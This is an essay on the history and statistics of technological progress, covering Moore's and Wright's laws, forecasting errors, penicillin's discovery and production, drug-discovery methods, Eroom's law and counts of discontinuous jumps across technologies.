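Making a junction transistor still took two years. Gordon Teal argued that the material should be a single crystal, in which the charges lasted 20 to 100 times longer than in a mass of small grains. Shockley ignored him, but Jack Morton, who was in charge of turning the transistor into a product, gave Teal some support. Teal and Morgan Sparks made the first practical junction transistor in April 1950.

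The point-contact transistor of December 1947 had almost no commercial impact. Only Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, seriously tried to mass-produce it. The company used it in telephone equipment as early as 1952, a short wait by the standards of most technologies, but the industry grew from the junction transistor. Shockley's original idea, a field-effect amplifier, also worked eventually. According to Bardeen, better materials had made such amplifiers possible by 1956, and chipmakers later built on that principle.

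### From a few data points to a shared plan

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and other components on a single piece of silicon. In 1965 chips were expensive, the military bought most of them, and critics doubted that they could ever be cheap. Manufacturers threw away most of the transistors they made, because only 10 to 20 per cent worked. If each transistor has a 20 per cent chance of working and a circuit needs eight, the chance that all eight work is 0.2⁸, or about one in 400,000.

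Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that at any time there was a number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Putting fewer on a chip wasted silicon and packaging, while putting more on it made too many chips fail. The cheapest number was then about 50 and had roughly doubled every year. If it kept doubling, it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

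Moore (2006) explains in *Moore's Law at 40* that he based his line on only a few points: a single transistor in 1959, a few Fairchild products, and a device with about 60 components that was still in the laboratory. He mainly wanted to persuade readers that chips would become cheap, and did not expect the extrapolation to be precise. Ten years after he made it, the most complex chips were close to the line.

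He then took the growth apart. By the annual doubling rule, complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed it to three sources, which multiply together:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices, with less wasted space | about 100 | 6.6 |
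| **All three together** | **about 64,000** | **16** |

Moore argued that cleverness was nearly used up as a source of growth, because the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left. He allowed for one more factor of four from cleverness. The other two sources had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, so he forecast that growth would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

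Moore had expected charge-coupled device memory to keep the old pace going for another five years, but stray radiation from the packaging erased its data. Manufacturers had to do without it, so the slowdown began immediately.

According to Moore, the industry did not analyse its pace at first. Later, companies recognised the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. In the 1990s they wrote it down in a national roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve. A chipmaker could then plan a product around machines that another company had not yet built.

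The plan turned a pattern that Moore had noticed into a target. It called for a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, each doubling the number of components in a given area. Once everybody knew this, companies tried to get ahead of their competitors by moving every two years instead, which sped up the doubling.

Keeping up required a long series of separate inventions. Engineers replaced aluminium wiring with copper and added tantalum nitride barriers to keep the copper stable. They stretched or compressed the silicon crystal so that charges moved through it faster. When the insulating layer in a transistor had shrunk to about 1.2 nanometres, a few molecules thick, current leaked through it, so Intel developed a different insulator that cut the leakage more than a hundredfold. In 2006 the industry was also working on printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light. The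 light had to reflect off mirrors more than thirty times, and each mirror returned only 60 or 70 per cent of it, so at most about two parts in 100,000 would remain.

Some of these were deliberate breakthroughs by ordinary standards, but none stands out on the curve. When density doubles every two years, an invention would have to raise it about 45-fold in one year to put it ten years ahead of the trend, because that is 5.5 doublings, or eleven years of normal progress. The accumulated effect was still large. Moore shows that a complete six-transistor memory cell from 2002 takes up only a fraction of the area of a single electrical contact on a 1978 chip.

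### Wright's law

Moore's law relates progress to time. An older rule relates it to experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. This regularity is called a learning curve, or Wright's law:

cost = a · x^(−b),

where x is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b = 0.322, that is 0.80, a fall of 20 per cent.

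Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units and the latest one costs $100. If each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20%, the cost is $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. At 10,000 units it is about $48, because 10^(−0.322) = 0.48, so a tenfold increase in total output cuts the cost by about half. That increase may take a year or two early on but decades for a mature product, whose cost then falls more slowly each year even though each doubling still cuts it by 20%.

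The two laws give the same forecast if total production grows by a constant percentage a year. If it doubles every three years and b is again 0.322, cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, or about 7 per cent a year. Nobody can then tell from the costs alone whether time or experience is responsible.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each rule to the data available at a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's came close behind because total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A rule based only on the current scale of production made worse short-range forecasts, which suggests that experience matters in addition to size.

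They also found that beer and gas pipelines improved along the same sort of curve as computing, only more slowly.

Their forecast errors grew steadily the further ahead they looked. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The likely error grew from a factor of two to about five. A government can learn from such a forecast that solar power is likely to become much cheaper, but not in which year it will undercut coal.

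Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. If K is the typical size of one year's shock, and the forecaster uses the last m years of changes to look h years ahead, then

expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m).

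The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of history (m = 5), the typical error is 1.1K one year ahead, 5.5K ten years ahead and 10K twenty years ahead. With 16 years of history, the twenty-year error drops to 6.7K.

They checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test properly. This is evidence that the trends were fairly stable, since old data would have made the forecasts worse if trends changed often. The data contain some clear breaks, but not enough to make the method unreliable.

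The 53 technologies were selected for success, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement. Those dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The remaining technologies improved at very different rates. Transistors became about 40 per cent cheaper a year, and solar panels about 10 per cent. Ammonia and aniline, the raw material of mauve, each fell in price by about 7 per cent a year over the dozen or so years in the data, long after the chemists' original discoveries. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the ones that change most are the hardest to forecast in absolute terms.

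The evidence is mixed on whether such methods underestimate or overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method, including those based on expert opinion, predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

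A good forecast also does not establish that production causes costs to fall. Falling costs may instead increase production, since cheaper goods sell better. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* but left this problem open. They also cite work in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. The direction of causation hardly matters for predicting next decade's price, but it matters a great deal to a government that plans to make a technology cheap by buying a lot of it.

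### How a smooth total can hide uneven parts

A steady curve may suggest that progress in the laboratory was steady too. It need not have been, and a little statistics explains why.

Suppose a year's progress is the sum of n independent contributions. Each adds 1 unit on average but is very unreliable, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 unit as well. The average total is n. Independent variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √n. Relative to the total, the variation is

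√n ÷ n = 1/√n.

A single contribution varies by 100 per cent of its average. The total of four varies by 50 per cent, the total of 25 by 20 per cent, and the total of 100 by 10 per cent. Improvements to chips multiply, so the same reasoning applies to the number of doublings. Next year's chip may therefore arrive more or less on schedule even though some projects fail and others succeed far beyond expectations.

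The cancellation depends on having many contributions of similar size that vary independently. If one contribution supplies half the progress on average, the total varies by at least 50 per cent, however many small ones make up the rest. If a common influence such as research budgets gives all 100 contributions a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, the total varies by 33 per cent instead of 10. The bend of 1975 is an example of dependence on one large contribution. Cleverness had supplied about two fifths of the doublings, and when it ran out, the many small improvements elsewhere could not make up for it.

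In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of the price of a transistor fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. That is 48 per cent of the average, about what four equal and independent contributions a year would produce. For DNA sequencing the figure was 99 per cent, about what a single contribution a year would produce. Prices also reflect gluts and shortages, so the technology improved more evenly than these percentages imply. Still, they suggest that the price curves look smooth largely because they cover decades. If each year's change is independent, a yearly variation of 48 per cent shrinks to about 10 per cent of the total change over 25 years, but a planner with two years to prepare gets little benefit from that averaging.

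### Was the curve smooth because companies aimed at it?

Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy. If manufacturers agree on the next generation's line width and spend whatever is needed to reach it on time, the curve is regular because they planned it. It would then be poor evidence that accumulation is naturally steady, and a doubtful guide to fields without such a plan, perhaps including AI. Moore largely agrees about the effect on his own industry, saying everybody knew they had to keep up with the curve or fall behind.

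The best reply is that the costs of beer, aluminium and polystyrene also fell roughly exponentially, though no worldwide committee set yearly targets for their prices. Moore's 1965 graph showed chip complexity growing roughly exponentially before the industry had his law to follow, but this is weak support because the graph had only a few points, all from one company.

Setting a target also cannot make an invention work. Moore wanted the charge-coupled memory to succeed and had built it into his forecast, but it did not succeed. For several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three, and their forecasts did not bring the cost down.

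Shared planning probably set the timing. The change from three years per chip generation to two came from competition around a known schedule, and the National Research Council's *21st Century Innovation Systems for Japan and the United States* (2009) confirms that progress in chips sped up in the late 1990s. The objection is therefore strongest against treating the chip industry's regular timing as typical, and much weaker against the broader finding that costs often fall at a fairly constant percentage rate. That finding also holds, with more noise, where nobody was keeping to a schedule.

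## What do the case histories from pharmaceuticals show?

Unlike chipmakers, who knew years ahead roughly what their next product would do, drug researchers often cannot tell whether a new drug will work, because it has to act on a disease inside a body they only partly understand. They have found drugs by testing many candidates, by designing molecules to act on a known part of a disease, and by noticing unexpected effects in patients. Penicillin came from both an apparent accident and years of deliberate work.

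### Fleming's plate

In the popular story, Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, went on holiday in the summer of 1928 and left on his bench some plates of staphylococci, bacteria that cause boils and blood poisoning. A mould spore drifted in through an open window and landed on one of the plates. When he returned on 3 September, the bacteria around the mould had dissolved.

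Fleming (1929) wrote in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* that he had exposed the plates to the air whenever he examined them, and that the mould was "not uncommon in the air of the laboratory". The paper does not mention a window. According to Dattani (2026), in *Science isn't a series of lucky accidents*, Fleming first said in a 1945 interview that the mould had come in through a window, but his colleagues said the window was rarely if ever open. In 1946 he told one audience that the mould had come through the window and another that he didn't know where it had come from.

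The order of events is a bigger problem. Penicillin disables the enzymes that a bacterium uses to rebuild its cell wall as it grows, so a growing cell bursts. A colony large enough to see consists mostly of mature or dead cells, which penicillin hardly affects. Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* describes several failed attempts to repeat the discovery. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over fully grown colonies and saw no change. In 1965 W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals onto such colonies, with the same result. The experiment works if the mould grows first, but no trained bacteriologist would knowingly sow bacteria on a plate that already had a large mould.

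Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department in 1928, took up the puzzle in 1964. He reasoned that the mould and the bacteria must have reached the plate at about the same time, and that something then delayed the bacteria's growth. Staphylococci grow best at 37 °C and hardly at all at 12 °C, while Fleming had found that his mould grew fastest at about 20 °C. If Fleming forgot to incubate the plate and the room was cool, the mould would have had a head start.

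Hare sowed a plate with both and left it on his bench in cold, wet weather. By the end of the fifth day it looked almost exactly like the photograph in Fleming's paper. The method worked reliably as long as the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. According to weather records, a heatwave ended in late July 1928, just as Fleming went on holiday. Over the next nine days the temperature rose above 20 °C only twice, and only slightly.

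Hare thought the spore had come from the floor below, where C. J. La Touche was growing moulds from the homes of asthma patients without hoods to keep spores out of the air. The spore also belonged to an unusually productive strain. An American expert later found only one other penicillin producer in a collection of 1,000 *Penicillium* strains (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*).

This version needs even more luck than the popular one, as Hare admitted. Kingston, in *Chance in the origins of antibiotics*, argues that one of the coincidences may not have been chance. Fleming had agreed to write a handbook chapter on staphylococci, and in 1927 three Dublin researchers published an experiment on variant colonies that involved growing the bacteria at room temperature. If Fleming was repeating their experiment, he left the plate out of the incubator on purpose. This is consistent with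 his own paper, where he wrote that he had been working with "staphylococcus variants".

The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein proposed a different history. Fleming's first notebook entry on the mould is dated 30 October, almost two months after he supposedly found the plate, and it describes a planned experiment in which the mould grew first. Fleming had earlier discovered lysozyme, a mild antibacterial substance in tears and mucus, and between 1922 and 1928 his group looked for it in fish eggs, snail slime, flowers and the tears of more than fifty species from London Zoo. Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming tested the mould for lysozyme too, and was surprised when it stopped bacteria that lysozyme could not.

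Blake finds this more likely than Hare's chain of coincidences. Dattani, who read many of Hare's notes and letters, sides with Hare. No record from September 1928 settles whether penicillin was an accident, as Hare argues. If Root-Bernstein is right, Fleming was looking for one antibacterial substance and found a much better one, which makes his discovery more like Goodyear's with rubber than Perkin's with dye.

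### From the plate to the pharmacy

Fleming injected his mould broth into a healthy rabbit and a healthy mouse and found it no more harmful than ordinary broth. He had two assistants try to purify the active substance, but it was too unstable for them to succeed. The main use he described was in the laboratory. Penicillin suppressed many common microbes but not the bacillus then associated with influenza, so a few drops on a plate made that bacillus easier to isolate.

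Little happened with penicillin for a decade. Gaynes credits the sulfa drugs that followed Domagk's Prontosil with reviving interest in antibacterial drugs. At Oxford, Howard Florey and the biochemist Ernst Chain began by studying lysozyme, which led Chain to Fleming's other papers. The mould was already in the building because Florey's predecessor had requested a sample for an unrelated test.

From then on the work was deliberate. In May 1940 the Oxford group infected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive. To make enough for patients, Norman Heatley and his colleagues grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and processed up to 500 litres of fluid a week. On 12 February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days, but the penicillin ran out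 and he died.

British factories were busy with the war, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States that summer. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, took up the problem in July. Its mould specialist, Kenneth Raper, later recalled how the yield rose, in an interview that UW–Madison (2017) published:

| Source of the improvement | Penicillin units per millilitre | Gain |
|---|---|---|
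| Oxford mould and methods, mid-1941 | about 4 | |
| Better growing medium, by Christmas 1941 | about 40 | 10 × |
| New mould, found on a cantaloupe | about 100 | 2.5 × |
| Best offshoots of that mould | 250 | 2.5 × |
| Mutant made with X-rays | 500 | 2 × |
| Mutant made with ultraviolet light | 900 | 1.8 × |

Multiplied together, the gains come to a factor of 225. The better medium contained corn steep liquor, a by-product of starch making. The laboratory wanted to find a use for the liquor, so it tried it in nearly everything it fermented. People sent soil samples from around the world to help find a better mould, but the best one came from a Peoria fruit market. Researchers obtained the mutants by irradiating the mould and screening what survived, not by designing them.

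The cantaloupe mould also grew well when submerged, while Fleming's grew properly only on a surface. Companies could therefore replace thousands of flasks with large tanks, once they had learned to keep the contents sterile, stirred, cool and aerated. Bubbling air through corn steep liquor produced so much foam that the drug company Squibb had to find an additive to stop it. Some companies worried that their investment in tanks would be wasted because chemists would soon make penicillin without mould.

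The US government examined more than 175 companies, chose 21 to make penicillin and gave them priority for building materials. Pfizer opened the first large commercial tank plant on 1 March 1944. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 1,660 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than 10 cents in 1949.

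Penicillin reached large-scale use about 16 years after Fleming's plate. Most of that time passed before the mouse experiment first showed that penicillin could cure an infected animal. Large-scale use followed about four years after that experiment, which is as long as ammonia took to get from Haber's demonstration to BASF's first plant.

A Dutch company's experience suggests that it helps a lot to know something is possible. In 1943, under German occupation, the yeast and spirits factory in Delft set out to make penicillin with only Fleming's 1929 paper to go on. Its scientists tested 18 strains from a Dutch collection and found one that worked. A Swiss journal smuggled to them in 1944 gave them details of the Allied methods, and by July they were growing the mould in milk bottles.

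### Why the syphilis figures hardly show it

By 1944 penicillin was the main treatment for syphilis in the British and American forces. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked for its effect in American death rates from 1916 to 2015 and found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest departure from the trend was equal to five years of progress and came in about 1940, before any American patient had received penicillin. Reported cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, or roughly 10 per cent a year. The largest single change in cases, in 1944, was equal to four years of progress, though the earlier trend for cases rests on only three years of data.

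Part of the explanation is that doctors already had a fairly good drug. Paul Ehrlich's Salvarsan, an arsenic compound, had largely replaced mercury from 1910, and doctors later combined such compounds with bismuth. Reported cure rates were above 90 per cent for patients who finished this treatment, but it took about a year of injections with serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients completed it. If so, it cured about 23 per cent of patients (0.9 × 0.25). Early penicillin treatment cured about 85 per cent in roughly eight days, and nearly everybody could finish it. AI Impacts warns that the two cure rates may use different definitions of success. If they are comparable, the share of patients cured rose almost fourfold, even though penicillin was no more likely to cure those who finished treatment.

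Even a fourfold gain need not cause a sudden fall in deaths. If deaths are already falling by 5 per cent a year, a drug that puts the trend ten years ahead in a single year has to deliver eleven years of progress, cutting deaths by 43 per cent. Penicillin could not do that while supplies were growing from enough for a few patients to enough for a country. Syphilis also kills slowly. If deaths came evenly between 10 and 30 years after infection, a perfect cure given only to newly infected people would not reduce deaths for ten years, and would then reduce them by a twentieth of the original number each year. Doctors treated older infections too, so the real effect came sooner, but it was still spread over years.

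Penicillin also wasn't the only cause of the decline. The US Surgeon General started a national campaign of testing, education and clinics in 1938. AI Impacts finds the early fall in deaths strange and says it may have misunderstood something.

Syphilis may be the wrong disease in which to look for a jump. Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, lists several other ways in which penicillin might have been discontinuous, including effectiveness, cost and life expectancy. Its advantage was probably greater against infections for which doctors had no good drug. One doctor who lived through the change, quoted in *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology*, recalled that "One day we could not save lives, or hardly any lives", and that the next day they could. Hospital-by-hospital records of deaths from staphylococcal blood poisoning would be a better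 test of that memory than national syphilis figures.

### Turning Fleming's accident into a method

Salvarsan came from screening. Ehrlich started with a substance that had some effect, made many variants and tested each one. For the next 20 years nobody found another drug of this kind against bacteria, despite exhaustive searches.

Selman Waksman, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, had spent his career on actinomycetes, bacteria that live in soil. Several times he had seen one microbe suppress another without recognising what it might mean, including in 1923, five years before Fleming discovered penicillin. Once it was clear from penicillin that a microbe could produce an effective drug, the drug company Merck paid for a search of Waksman's collection. Within months his laboratory had found streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked well against tuberculosis.

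In the basic test, a researcher grew a soil microbe on a plate, added disease-causing bacteria and looked for a clear zone where they failed to grow. This turned Fleming's observation into a routine, with the mould and the bacteria in the right order. In the 1940s and 1950s such searches produced chloramphenicol, erythromycin, vancomycin and many other antibiotics. According to Kingston, child deaths from tuberculosis in Western countries fell by 90 per cent in the nine years from 1950.

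Screening could also find a drug among compounds that had existed for decades. Chemists first made isoniazid in 1912, but nobody gave it the right test until 1951, when three companies independently showed that it worked against tuberculosis.

The boom faded after the 1960s, largely because researchers kept finding the same antibiotics. Suppose one antibiotic occurs in one soil microbe in 100 and another in one in 100,000. A laboratory that tests 100,000 microbes can expect to find the rare one once and the common one 1,000 times, and it has to identify each find before it can discard the duplicates. Each antibiotic discovered made the next one more expensive to find, and companies turned to modifying the antibiotics they already had.

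In the 1990s, once researchers could read bacterial genomes, drug companies tried again. They picked out proteins that bacteria need and screened for chemicals that block them. Payne and colleagues reported in 2007 that GlaxoSmithKline had run 70 large screening campaigns of this kind between 1995 and 2001 and got only five promising compounds. Many chemicals that block a bacterial protein in a test tube cannot get into the living bacterium or stay there. New antibiotics are also a poor investment, because doctors hold them in reserve and bacteria become resistant to those in wide use. Gaynes reports that drug companies have nearly abandoned the field.

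### Designing a drug for a known target

Imatinib is probably the best-known drug that began with knowledge of a disease's cause. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. During the 1980s several groups found that the exchange joins two genes, BCR and ABL, and that the combined gene produces an enzyme that is always switched on and keeps the cell dividing. In 1990 researchers put the combined gene into the bone marrow of mice, and the mice developed a similar leukaemia.

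By then any cancer researcher could see which enzyme to block, but few were confident that a drug could do so safely. The enzyme is a kinase, which moves a phosphate group from the fuel molecule ATP to another protein. Human cells contain hundreds of kinases, and they all hold ATP in a similar pocket, so a drug that blocked one kinase's pocket might well block many others and poison the patient.

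At the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, a group under Nicholas Lydon started with a compound that a screen had selected because it blocked a kinase other than ABL. The chemist Jürg Zimmermann then made a series of additions to it. One made it act on ABL, another, a single methyl group, stopped it from acting on the original kinase, and a third made it soluble enough to take as a pill. Brian Druker, an oncologist in Oregon, tested the resulting compound on patients' cells, and in 1996 the collaborators reported that it had reduced the growth of leukaemia colonies by 92 to 98 per cent while sparing normal cells.

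The first patient took imatinib in June 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who had not responded to the standard treatment and who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 2001. In the main later trial, about 83 per cent of the patients who started on imatinib were alive after ten years.

The drug was designed deliberately, but only in part. The starting compound came from a screen aimed at something else. Researchers learned only later that the drug was so selective because it fits ABL in its switched-off shape, which differs more from one kinase to another than the switched-on shape does. The drug also blocks a second enzyme that drives a rare gut tumour, which gave doctors another treatment that the chemists had not set out to make.

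Imatinib was approved forty-one years after the discovery of the abnormal chromosome, but less than three years after the first patient received the drug. As with ammonia, outsiders knew the goal for years but could not tell when somebody would find the right substance. Imatinib is an unusually favourable case because early chronic myeloid leukaemia depends almost entirely on one faulty enzyme, while many other cancers have several drivers and can switch between them.

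### Sildenafil

Sildenafil, sold as Viagra, also began as a designed drug. Pfizer's chemists in Sandwich, England, wanted to relax blood vessels in people with high blood pressure or angina. Cells in the vessel wall relax when a messenger molecule called cyclic GMP builds up in them, and an enzyme called PDE5 breaks it down. The chemists set out to block PDE5 and succeeded with sildenafil.

Sildenafil did little for angina, but in early trials, men who took repeated doses reported erections. Other scientists were then working out that erections depend on the same chemical messenger that the drug affected. This gave Pfizer an explanation for the side effect and a reason to think it was real. Without that work, the reports might have remained a curiosity. Pfizer began testing the drug for impotence in 1993, and the FDA approved it in March 1998.

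Chemists designed sildenafil to act on a chosen target, and it acted on it as intended, but they were wrong about which organ would respond most. So although they designed the molecule deliberately, its first approved use was an accident. In 2005 the FDA also approved it for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which was much closer to the original plan.

Medicine may be especially open to discoveries of this kind. Dattani doubts many stories of accidental discovery but expects this type to survive scrutiny, because side effects are hard to predict. A trial also gives a drug to hundreds of people while doctors record what happens. The drug can then reach its new use quickly, since much of the safety testing is already done. Men could already treat impotence effectively by injecting a drug before sex. Sildenafil replaced the injection with a treatment they were willing to take,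 much as penicillin replaced an earlier effective treatment for syphilis.

### Which way finds the most drugs?

Researchers still argue about a count that David Swinney and Jason Anthony published in 2011. They traced the origins of 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Seventy-five were first-in-class, which UNC's *Two main pathways* defines as using a new mechanism to treat a condition. Another 164 were followers, similar to existing drugs.

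In phenotypic screening, researchers test substances on cells or animals and look for a useful effect, whatever causes it. In a target-based search, they first choose a molecule involved in the disease and then look for something that acts on it. Fifty of the first-in-class drugs were small molecules, the kind that chemists can usually make into pills. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of those and target-based work only 17, although the industry had concentrated on targets. Among the followers, target-based work produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30.

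*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) attributes 78 of the 113 first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013, or 69 per cent, to target-based work. This is evidence against the conclusion, which many readers had drawn, that understanding a disease helps people copy drugs more than it helps them invent new ones. Target-based work was the newer method, and drugs take so long to develop that many of its products had not reached the market by 2008.

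The two studies also count differently. The earlier study's comparison of 28 with 17 leaves out 25 biologics (large molecules such as antibodies), which researchers usually make against a chosen target. Adding them to the target-based group gives 42 out of 75, a majority. The later study defines phenotypic screening more narrowly. It puts 25 drugs in a separate group because their discoverers started from compounds with known effects, which leaves only eight under phenotypic screening.

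Sadri (2023) looked back over about 150 years and found that target-based tests had produced only 9.4 per cent of all approved small-molecule drugs. That figure includes the many decades before anybody could test a drug on an isolated target, so it is a better description of where existing drugs came from than of what a company should do now. The 2014 count is the best guide to recent practice. But none of the counts can show which method is more productive, because they include only successes, not the number of attempts or the money spent on each.

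All these categories describe deliberate searches. A company that tests half a million chemicals on diseased cells is looking for a drug, even if it doesn't know which chemical will work or why.

### Eroom's law

The record for the industry as a whole is discouraging. Scannell, Blanckley, Boldon and Warrington reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with the name spelled backwards. If N₀ is the number of drugs per billion dollars at the start, the number after t years is

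N = N₀ × 2^(−t/9).

By 2010 a billion dollars bought about one eightieth as many new drugs as in 1950. That is a fall of about 7 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which the price of ammonia fell in Farmer and Lafond's data.

The tools of research improved enormously over the same period. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster from the 1970s on, and the cost of screening a chemical against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. These gains did not produce the large increase in new medicines that someone following only those figures would have forecast, so steady progress in the parts of a process evidently does not guarantee progress in its end result.

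Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes for the decline in the efficiency of drug research. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on the good older drugs, which become cheap when their patents expire, much as a new song would struggle if everyone already had the Beatles' records for free. The second is that regulators ask for more evidence after each scandal and rarely relax the rules. The third is that companies tended to add staff and money whether or not these helped. The fourth is that the industry put too much faith in studying molecular targets and screening huge numbers of chemicals, and gave up older methods that had worked better than people realised.

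The causes are hard to separate because all four grew over the same decades. The first fits heart disease, which already has excellent cheap drugs. It fits Alzheimer's disease less well, because research there mostly failed even when there were almost no existing treatments to improve on.

Scannell and Jack Bosley gave the fourth cause a mathematical basis in 2016. A screen is useful only if its results predict what happens in patients. Suppose the correlation between the two is ρ and a company takes the best of n candidates. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of its choice is

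ρ × (expected highest score among n candidates),

measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected highest score is about 3.2 for 1,000 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, testing ten times as many candidates raises the expected quality from 1.6 to 1.9. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 and still testing only 1,000 achieves the same. A slightly more realistic test can thus be worth as much as a machine that works ten times faster.

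This helps explain why antibiotics came so quickly in the 1940s. A drug that kills bacteria on a plate or in a mouse often kills the same bacteria in a person, so crude tests were reliable. No mouse model predicts as well whether a drug will work against Alzheimer's disease in people. As companies ran out of diseases with reliable tests, they moved on to diseases without them, and faster machines could not compensate for the lack of good tests.

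A count of approvals is a crude metric, too. Penicillin and a slightly altered blood pressure pill each count as one approval, no matter how many people they help. If drugs have become more valuable on average, Eroom's law overstates the decline.

The decline in new drugs per dollar seems to have stopped around 2010, and Ringel and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the number had been rising modestly since then. They attributed the rise mainly to better information about which targets matter, much of it from human genetics, but also to a shift towards cancers and rare diseases and to more flexible regulators. The FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 50 in 2024 and slightly fewer in 2025, but research spending also rose, so efficiency improved much less than approvals did. Even if new drugs per dollar had doubled since 2010, the figure in 2026 would be about one fortieth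 of what it was in 1950.

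## How common are jumps and accidents across technologies?

Penicillin, nylon and the transistor are famous because they mattered, so cases like these can't show how often technologies jump or how often people find them by accident. Several researchers have tried to count jumps or accidents. None had a random sample of technologies, though their samples are skewed in different ways.

### Counting jumps

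AI Impacts looked for technologies whose progress might have jumped. Its researchers searched online, drew on what they already knew and offered bounties for suggestions. For each technology, they chose one or more metrics, preferring those with existing records, and compared every new data point with the previous trend. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights and deaths from syphilis.

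| | 10 years early or more | 100 years early or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jumps found** | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| **Separate events behind them** | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| **Trends with at least one, out of 38** | 20 | 15 | 12 |

There are fewer events than jumps because one event can cause jumps in more than one metric, as the Eiffel Tower did for several height records.

Large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in a trend on average, although they made up only 1.4 per cent of new data points. The other 86 per cent came from smaller or less clear steps, even though the researchers had picked these trends because they appeared to contain jumps.

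The ten events behind the large robust jumps are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the yttrium superconductor of 1987. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, according to Grace, the record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. The pyramid reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, and within roughly a century four more pyramids had raised the record to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything more than a fifth taller than that until 1889.

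Whether a technology counts as a jump can depend on the exact wording of the metric, as the transatlantic telegraph shows. Until 1858, the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, which put the speed of a very short message about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. But at that rate 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, so a letter of that length would have travelled just as fast by sea. The cable also failed after about a month.

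None of the ten events was an accident. People set out to build the pyramid, the ship, the cables, the bridge and the weapons, and the superconductor came from a deliberate search. The method partly guarantees this, because it needs a long record of past progress, which usually exists only for things people already care about and are trying to improve. The accidental discovery of mauve, for example, had no earlier trend to compare it with. The count is therefore good evidence that deliberate work can produce jumps, but almost no evidence about accidents.

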